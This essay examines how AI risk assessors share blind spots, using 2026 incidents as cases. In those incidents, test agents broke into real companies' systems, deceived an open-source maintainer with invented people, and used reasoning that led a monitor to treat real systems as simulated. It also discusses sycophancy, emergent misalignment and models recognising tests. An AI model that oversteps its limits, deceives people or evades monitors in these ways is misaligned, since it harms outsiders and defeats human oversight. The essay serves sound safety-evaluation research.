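To estimate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% (or 50%) of the time. A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for three hours or can do every job that takes a person that long.

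Forecasters and labs both rely on this measure. The forecasting institute's panel predicts the measure's future values, and Todd uses it to score forecasts. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the model behind later forecasts by *AI 2027*'s creators originally used it to predict when companies would value AI coding more than their human programmers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites it as outside evidence that AI is improving faster. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers, including US officials, watch it as one sign of progress. METR also worked with the forecasting institute on a survey, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how they would interpret several hypothetical results on AI's ability to do AI research.

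The measure becomes less reliable as models improve. When a model succeeds on nearly all of the tasks, the estimate of its ability depends on the few longest and hardest ones, so a handful of results can change it a great deal. Creating more long tasks is expensive because each one takes many hours of human work. Cheating can also distort the results, as AISI says it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

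A simple forecast shows how an error in the time horizon would spread. If the current horizon is *H* and it doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches a target *T* is:

months until target = *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

Suppose the horizon is 3.1 hours and doubles every seven months, and the target is a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The horizon would need to double 5.75 times, which would take 40 months. If the true horizon is only half as long, reaching the target would take seven months longer. If the horizon instead doubles every ten months, it would take 17 months longer. In either case, everyone who used the original two figures would be too early by the same amount.

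Some evidence suggests that forecasts depend less on this measure than one might fear. The 2026 update to the *AI 2027* creators' model added evidence about how much AI speeds up work and about AI companies' revenue, and its predicted dates moved only slightly earlier. However, much of the new evidence presumably comes from the AI companies, so it too has common sources.

Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They consider this shared shift a stronger signal because they describe the methods as independent. But the people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build forecasting models can all see the same benchmark results. Three AI models also wrote most of the report's first draft, though people directed the work and checked the facts. The shared shift is good evidence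 that something has changed, but weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be.

Similar dates can also mean different things. The median expert on the forecasting institute's panel gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held both views would consider AGI more likely than not by a later date, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. An official who compared the 2050 figure with the 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues report from a survey of AI researchers could mistake two different estimates for close agreement.

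### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees about AI for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study). But 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, the employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while working Americans expected 28%.

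The groups reasoned about the economy in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. For tasks that AI is well suited to, 59% of employees said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use it at work. The groups therefore agree about what AI can do now, but not about how much time it saves.

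Experience may not be the whole explanation. People who already expect rapid progress are probably more likely to join Anthropic, and employees hear one another's views every day. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 1,334 independent people would be. The surveys also differed in that only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out.

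The public's expectations were fairly stable. When the polling company asked another 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39%. Nobody knows yet which group is more accurate about 2030. A lab and a government institute could likewise agree on every current test result and still disagree about which dangers to prepare for.

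## Risks that everyone missed at once

A wrong forecast is easy to find because someone wrote a number down. A hazard that nobody considered leaves no such record. To identify one, we have to compare what assessors published before it came to light with what they could have known, and anyone who goes looking for blind spots this way will tend to find them. A case should therefore pass four tests before it counts as a shared blind spot:

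1. The hazard was knowable. Evidence of it existed, or someone could have produced the evidence with the methods of the time.
2. Several assessors missed it, so it was absent from their tests, reports and precautions.
3. They missed it for a common reason, such as relying on the same test, firm or assumption.
4. A different source would have revealed it, and preferably did.

Requiring a different source excludes problems that are hard for everyone, because an assessor who had read other material would have failed on those too.

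A risk that everyone missed is different from one that an institution knew about but judged unlikely, tolerable or someone else's job. Discounting a known risk may be a worse mistake than ignorance, but more varied sources won't correct it, because the institution already had the information. The best way to tell the two cases apart is to look for a document from before the event that names the hazard.

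Only evidence from before the event should count, because hints look much clearer afterwards. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

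The known cases are also a skewed sample, because hazards that someone catches early rarely make the news, and no one can list the hazards that everyone is still missing. A few well-known failures can show that shared blind spots happen, but not how often.

### One testing firm and four labs

The strongest case involves Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability for several labs. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

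The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies in a mock network. Anthropic and OpenAI say their models' instructions said there was no internet access, but the machines were online. One exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a company's private data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company name that matched a real but little-known web domain. In most runs the models stayed inside the mock network. In a few, they found the real company online and broke into its systems.

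Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its target in four runs, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

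Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about any of this until a separate incident became public. In July, the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an AI agent in its systems and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a group of its own models. They had broken out of a test environment that OpenAI ran itself and were looking for the answers to ExploitGym. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began checking 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. It had identified its three incidents by the next day.

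| | When its models reached real systems | When it learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to July | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic (a fourth incident) | January | August | September |
| Irregular | | 27 July, from Anthropic | mid-August |
| OpenAI | not given in its disclosure | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | early July | late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
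| Google | May | end of July | 18 September |

Google waited longest to confirm its involvement. It felt that the incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Outsiders could have guessed that Google might be involved, since Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) had named it as a client of Irregular five weeks before Google confirmed anything. But Irregular declined to answer when Martin asked on 7 August whether other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026).

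The accounts disagree on when the incidents happened and how many evaluation scenarios were involved. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's but not Anthropic's or Meta's. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Meta's in early July. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says each of its three incidents happened in a different scenario.

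The organisations also describe the cause differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the firm. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, and mentioned time pressure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that normally had internet access. If so, each side may have thought the other was handling containment.

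### Why the fault lasted for months

Anthropic found the attacks in only six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs in full would have had only a 4% chance of finding one. They would have needed to read about 15,000 to have a 50% chance.

Automatic monitoring was also difficult. Irregular points out that logs of hacking tests are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags almost everything. The real intrusions usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to finish a round of testing.

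But the open connection was much easier to find than the attacks. Someone could have checked for it before the exercise by trying to reach an outside website from the test machines. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped, as would monitoring the logs during the tests. Irregular and four labs all missed a hazard that they could have found.

Anthropic's first scan left out a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR to review. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Claude was mostly reading transcripts of Claude models, so the search may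 have missed cases that Claude tends to misjudge.

### Whether a shared supplier is a shared source

One could object that this was a shared technical fault, not a shared source of information. The open connection would have let models reach real systems whatever the labs thought about it, so this wouldn't show that the labs had made the same error of judgement.

The labs did, however, share the mistaken belief that the tests were sealed off. Each had some way to check. Anthropic had its own transcripts and found the problem within two days once it looked. Meta's security team later reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity. It seems that the labs hadn't looked earlier because they assumed the environment was isolated, and they all relied partly on Irregular for information about that.

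The case is weaker evidence about the most important judgements, which are about how dangerous the models are. Irregular's mistake concerned its test conditions. An open connection could have affected the scores too, as it did when models looked up solutions to Cybench, but the disclosures are about intrusions and contain no information on whether it did. A shared supplier gives several labs the same error only on questions where they accept its claims or use its results.

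### One fault counted several times

Each lab's announcement looked like further evidence that AI companies were losing control of their models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, counted Meta as the third lab whose agents had "gone rogue". TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* said it seemed as if every frontier model had broken free. When Meta's case became public, the programmer Simon Willison introduced it with "Stop me if you've heard this one before" (Willison, 2026).

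Public records of AI incidents have the same problem. The OECD's incident monitor has one entry for Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and another for Meta's, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). A third entry, *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines Meta's case with an unrelated court ruling. The AI Incident Database also lists Meta's case under its own number, *Incident 1649*. The entries describe the cause correctly, but a researcher who counted them to measure a trend would double count.

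After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Those two were the most independent of the series, because OpenAI's models had broken out of OpenAI's own environment, while Anthropic's had used an open connection at Irregular. The later announcements by Meta and Google added less evidence of a pattern because they involved Irregular again.

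Irregular went further and said that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can have the same root cause and still be separate. The Record also noted that Irregular's post gave no total. The firm had an obvious interest in a low count, and the labs had an interest in blaming their supplier.

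Irregular's case counts as one failure when measuring how often test environments fail. A count of the organisations affected would start from the eight intrusions listed in the labs' first disclosures (three each for Anthropic and Google, one each for OpenAI and Meta). Some of these may involve the same company, because Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name.

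At least seven models from four companies attacked real systems when tests were badly sealed. These cases are stronger evidence of how models behave in such tests than a single case would be, but weaker than seven independent cases, because all the models were doing exercises by the same firm.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

The organisations also gave similar first explanations for the models' behaviour. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning the model's values and judgement. Claude had been told everything was simulated and had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Irregular said the matching-name incident showed nothing notable about any particular model. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned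 either.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, where Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. To test that explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model shown single pieces of evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

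Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The internal model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model usually continued the attack in researchers' reruns.

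Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They missed only the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can therefore make the same mistake as the model, and the July report contained that mistake too. Google might still be right about Gemini, which stopped after finding that it had reached real companies, but Google's statement reports no comparable experiments.

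Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None had included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

### A similar incident that AISI caught

While Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, AISI had a separate incident unconnected to Irregular. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

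The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), and the public soon afterwards. Irregular's fault had gone unnoticed for about six months.

AISI ran its own test environment and its own security staff watched the network, so it didn't have to assume that a supplier was watching. But its problem was also easier to detect. Agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs, compared with one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. General security monitoring raised the alert because the agent had sent data through an anonymity network. An agent that did nothing so conspicuous might have misbehaved for longer before anyone noticed.

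This was mostly a known risk that AISI had discounted. It had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, but it had not expected agents to deceive real people. AISI says its settings were common practice, so other testers had probably accepted the same risk. If several institutions discount the same risk, for instance because they follow the same convention, their errors are as correlated as if none of them had heard of it.

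Neither AISI's test nor Irregular's had monitoring designed to catch a model leaving its assignment while the test was running. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, told Fortune she was surprised the labs weren't watching in real time. AI testers may share a blind spot here that security specialists would have noticed, but Moussouris was speaking after the incidents, when the gap was easier to see.

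Because the two environments were unrelated, they also provide better evidence about Mythos 5 than several disclosures about Irregular could. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's tests. It misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Anthropic separately found that, of the models it tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to attack outsiders. However, AISI's runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be.

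### Chatbots that tell people what they want to hear

Psychological harm from chatbots is a less clear-cut case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or prone to flatter and agree with users. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health.

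OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy under control. Results looked good in the usual automated tests and in a small user trial, whose measures included the same kind of ratings.

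The trial was a poor check on the training because both rewarded answers that people liked, and people often like flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, but expert testers relied on their own impressions from talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five leading AI assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) reported that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to recognise and manipulate the users who were easy to manipulate, even when these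 were only 2% of the total, while treating the others normally.

Warnings also came from outside AI research. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he had no data on how many people this might affect.

The documents that governments share were slower to include the problem. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, sorted risks under headings such as fake content, cyber attacks, biological weapons, unreliability, bias, loss of control, jobs, privacy and copyright. None of the headings was about harm to people from their own conversations with a chatbot. The 2026 edition came out after newspapers and lawsuits had made the subject prominent. Its section on risks to human autonomy covers AI companions and reports that a small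 share of their users show signs of greater loneliness.

The hazard was clearly knowable, and other sources did reveal it. It is less clear that assessors had missed it. Anthropic staff had written much of the research on sycophancy. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk for a while, and its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o had a section on users becoming emotionally attached to the model. The company was researching emotional reliance but hadn't made it part of its pre-release tests. OpenAI, at least, seems to have known about the risk and given it low priority rather than missed it.

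The common cause is also uncertain. Many people in AI safety concentrated on catastrophes, while attachment to chatbots was more often studied in AI ethics and psychiatry, so the gap in the 2025 report could reflect what its writers usually read. But the writers also had to choose from a very long list of risks, and a company whose product people enjoy using has commercial reasons to overlook the harm. Checking whether assessors without commercial interests, such as government institutes, had tests for psychological harm before April 2025 could help distinguish these explanations. If the report's writers had read about the harm and left it out, their reading can't explain the gap.

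### A result that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of answering coding requests with code that contained a security flaw, without telling the user. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

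In this case, the team took a rare precaution against hindsight bias. Before publication, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans, without knowing which were real, so they couldn't claim afterwards that they had expected them. Rating a result as surprising isn't quite the same as predicting that it won't happen, but it is much better evidence than people's memories of what they thought.

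Several assessors had therefore missed the hazard. It was knowable in the sense that many people could have done the experiment, because OpenAI had let outside developers train GPT-4o since August 2024. But they would have needed a reason to try it, and even Betley, Tan and colleagues found the effect by accident.

Earlier research offered only hints of this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) had shown that further training on harmless examples can make a model more willing to obey harmful requests. A reader of that paper might have expected the flawed-code model to refuse less often, but would have had little reason to expect it to volunteer hostile opinions when asked about something else.

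No other source seems to have contained the answer, so more varied reading probably wouldn't have helped. The problem seems to have been hard for everyone. Still, a psychologist who studies how character develops might have found the result less surprising than AI researchers did. A good test would be to ask people from other fields to pick out the real results from the team's list. If they could, the case for a shared blind spot would be much stronger.

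The finding spread quickly after publication, and once other groups knew the problem existed, they could work on it. By June 2025, OpenAI had found patterns of activity inside a model that accounted for much of the effect, and had shown that a small amount of training on good examples could reverse it.

### When one assessor saw what another did not

Assessors sometimes catch what others miss. Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of that report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

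METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied only on the public version, including a government official, would probably have been too confident in the monitoring, however carefully they read it. Here a different source changed an assessor's view, as the argument from information diets predicts.

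METR and Anthropic reached the same overall verdict, but their reasons also matter, because METR's will stop applying if models become capable enough, even if nothing else changes. The withheld examples METR saw came from Anthropic, so they couldn't reveal anything that Anthropic had failed to record. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, every assessor who uses that test will be too reassured. Meta (2026) followed up and found signs that recognising tests had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release. These were mostly outside evaluations with publicly available materials. This is a reason to worry about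 assessors using the same public tests, although three evaluations are too few to establish a pattern.

People with no role in assessing AI also caught some problems. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's models before anyone knew whose they were, and an open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code from AISI's test. The public registry's security system automatically removed Mythos 5's software. But victims can't be relied on for warnings. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

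These examples count against the claim that nobody fills the gap, if it means that some risks are never noticed by anyone. A more realistic concern is that people notice them late. The warning from the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to find the fault at Irregular within days, but the fault had already existed for months. Anthropic was also lucky to get the warning, which came from an unrelated incident at another lab.

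Only one of the four main cases, Irregular's, meets every criterion. The error in that case was about how safely labs were testing their models, not about how dangerous the models are.

| Case | Knowable at the time? | Missed by several assessors? | Common cause? | Would a different source have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection in Irregular's tests | Yes, by checking the connection | Yes, by Irregular and four labs | Yes, one firm's test environment, which the labs assumed was sealed | Yes, a separate incident led to its discovery |
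| Agents' actions in AISI's test | Partly: AISI knew the risk of internet access but didn't expect deception | No, AISI caught it within days | Partly: other testers used similar settings | Yes, network monitoring did |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Yes, researchers had published warnings | Partly: OpenAI knew of the risk but didn't test for it | Unclear: reading, priorities and commercial interests all fit | Yes, psychiatry and research on sycophancy |
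| Emergent misalignment | Only by doing the experiment | Yes, the result surprised researchers | No clear sign of one | Probably not |

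## Ways to make assessments less dependent, and what they cost

Labs that check a supplier's test environment themselves need staff time for every test, and most other ways of giving one assessor information that the others lack also take a lot of resources. Changing how people combine their existing judgements takes fewer, but it can't reveal a hazard that none of them knows about.

### Correcting an average for what everyone knows

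*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes a correction called *pivoting*. It requires each judge to give an estimate and answer one extra question, which is to guess the average of everyone else's estimates.

Suppose each forecaster in a large group averages the result of the same published test with the result of a private one. The true answer is 20 months, and the private tests average 20, but the published test gives 28.

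1. The forecasts average 24 months.
2. Each forecaster knows that the others saw the published test, and expects their private tests to match his or her own best estimate. Their guesses about one another therefore lie closer to the published figure and average 26.
3. The two-month gap shows which way the published test is pulling the group, so the correction moves the average two months the other way, to 22.

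If *F* is the average forecast and *G* is the average guess about the others, there are two simple versions:

minimal pivot = *F* + (*F* − *G*)

neutral pivot = *F* + 2(*F* − *G*)

Rilling proposed the neutral pivot, which gives exactly 20 here. For the ten forecasters in the earlier example, the minimal pivot reduces the error variance of the average from 0.275 to 0.119, and the neutral pivot reduces it to 0.100, close to the 0.091 from pooling all the tests.

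The neutral pivot was more accurate than the plain average in each of 12 datasets, on topics including calories, grocery prices, basketball and trivia. It reduced the typical error by 9% for calories but by only 3% for one set of basketball games.

Pivoting helps least when assessors have little information of their own. If private information makes up a share *k* of the average forecast, Rilling's model implies that a pivot of strength *s* (1 for minimal, 2 for neutral) removes a fraction *sk* of the average's error. When *k* is one half, as in the example, the neutral pivot removes the whole error. When *k* is a tenth, it removes only a fifth, and when everyone relies entirely on the same benchmark, it removes nothing.

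A stronger pivot can make the answer worse. At a strength of 5, the example's answer would be 14 months, further from the truth than the original 24. Pivoting also fails if people misjudge one another for some other reason. Suppose the forecasts correctly average 20, but all the forecasters think their colleagues are complacent and guess that the average is 24. The neutral pivot then gives 12. Rare events are another difficulty. In coin-flipping experiments reported in the online appendix to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, the minimal pivot tended to help less when the true probability was close to 0 or 1.

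*Extremising* moves an average probability towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar explain it in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2015) with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should say there is a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If they saw the same flip, their combined answer should also be 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it should be 4/5. Their forecasts are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them alone which answer is right.

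A common method raises the average odds to a power *a*:

extremised odds = (average odds)^*a*

For the coins, the average odds are 2 to 1, so the right power is 1 if the forecasters saw the same flip and 2 if they saw different ones. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the general rule that forecasts by close collaborators need little extremising, while those from very different sources need a lot. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a version of extremising as a state-of-the-art method. But choosing *a* for combined judgements of AI risk requires knowing how much the assessors' information overlaps, and nobody has measured that.

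Extremising can badly underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance before anyone investigates, and two assessors independently find evidence that raises it to 5%. Together, their evidence should raise it to about 22%. Extremising with a power of 2 gives 0.3%, because it treats any probability below 50% as evidence that the event won't happen. If the two assessors had read the same report, the answer should have stayed at 5%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also considers making the average less extreme.

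### Judging first and conferring afterwards

Regulators who decide before they see one another's decisions can't start an informational cascade. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews laboratory experiments on cascades and reports that groups wasted information much as the theory predicts. Participants who trusted their own evidence over the crowd's helped the people who came after them. But participants didn't always break a cascade when their private evidence was strong enough to justify it, which is a reason to collect judgements before a cascade begins.

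In a Delphi study, a method RAND developed in the 1950s, people make separate estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's. The case for the separate estimates is stronger than the case for the revisions. Seeing one another's numbers didn't reliably help the students in Zurich, though discussing reasons seemed to help Navajas's groups. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people shared their answers repeatedly, and confident wrong answers became more common. People who had first admitted they weren't sure learned more than those who had been confidently wrong. A panel could therefore let its members answer "not sure", and publish the first round of answers as well as the last so that readers can see how much of the agreement came before the discussion.

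Astronomers did something similar when they made an image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope. Four teams worked in isolation, used different methods and compared their images only at the end. This protected them from copying one another's mistakes, but they all used the same telescope data, so a fault in it could have distorted all four images.

AI evaluators could likewise file a dated judgement with a third party before reading the lab's results. This takes time, which is scarce in testing rounds as short as Irregular's. An evaluator who hasn't seen the lab's results may also repeat the lab's work. Recruiting enough experts is hard too, as it was for the Delphi study of AI-assisted hacking. Separate first judgements also don't remove the influence of material that everyone read beforehand.

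### Real and assigned dissent

Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes Nemeth's account of one experiment, in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award, while a third person either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere and others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. The researchers then counted and classified the participants' own thoughts about the case.

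An earlier study suggested that a devil's advocate mostly makes people think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared real dissent with devil's advocates whose own opinion matched the assigned one, contradicted it or was unknown. They measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and real dissent produced better results than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

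A lab's own *red team*, staff assigned to attack its safety case, may therefore prompt less new thinking than a critic who believes the case is wrong. The red team can still find technical faults, which Nemeth's experiments didn't measure. Real disagreement isn't always enough either, as Stasser and Titus found in groups whose members started out supporting different options. Choosing reviewers for their disagreement also means spending time on objections that turn out to be wrong, and a dissenter may still rely on the same benchmark as everyone else.

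### Separate tests and testing firms

Using separate tests keeps a fault in one benchmark from misleading everyone, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Each test also needs its own security, and the incidents of summer 2026 showed how important this is.

For a generation, security companies have kept dangerous software in sandboxes with no internet connection. After the incidents, they and the AI labs began to debate whether to connect some sandboxes to the internet, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that a test should be as close as possible to the real threat, and he and others have suggested giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments. If every assessor used a sealed sandbox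 while attackers used the live internet, the assessors might all underestimate the same models. But a model with internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, added monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them. Several teams worked on this with help from the NCSC, and AISI could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September. For those weeks, one of the few sources of cyber evidence independent of the labs' benchmarks was partly unavailable.

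More test environments mean more places where containment can fail. Suppose each environment has a 5% chance of a serious fault each year. If five labs share one environment, the chance that a fault affects all five is 5%. If each lab has its own and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault rises to 23%, but the chance that all five labs have one in the same year falls to about one in three million. The expected number of affected labs is the same in both cases. Irregular is developing standards with others in the industry. These could make faults rarer everywhere, but an oversight in the standards would affect everyone who follows them.

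Outside evaluators also need access to a lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the intrusion at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a lab monitors models that only its own staff use. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

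In September 2026, AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, a signatory, wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. It is in early talks to have Hugging Face become one of its evaluators. Hugging Face's security team detected OpenAI's models, so it would bring experience that a testing firm may lack.

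OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concluded that they fell short of the access Altman had promised. Apollo, one of the four, says OpenAI narrowed Apollo's four-month project. This could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

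Greater access can also make an evaluator more dependent on the lab's view of the risks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and publish the results. This gives both sides a definite question, but evaluators who examine only the developer's claims may never consider a hazard the developer hasn't thought of. They would also need time and access to investigate their own questions.

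Separate tests are also hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's challenges and on AISI's Zero Energy range come from different tasks, so readers can't use them to tell whether one evaluator elicited better performance from the model than the other. Evaluators could all run a small common set of tasks before their own, though this would duplicate some work. If their results on the common set differed, the difference would have to come from how they ran the model.

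### Evidence from outside the tests

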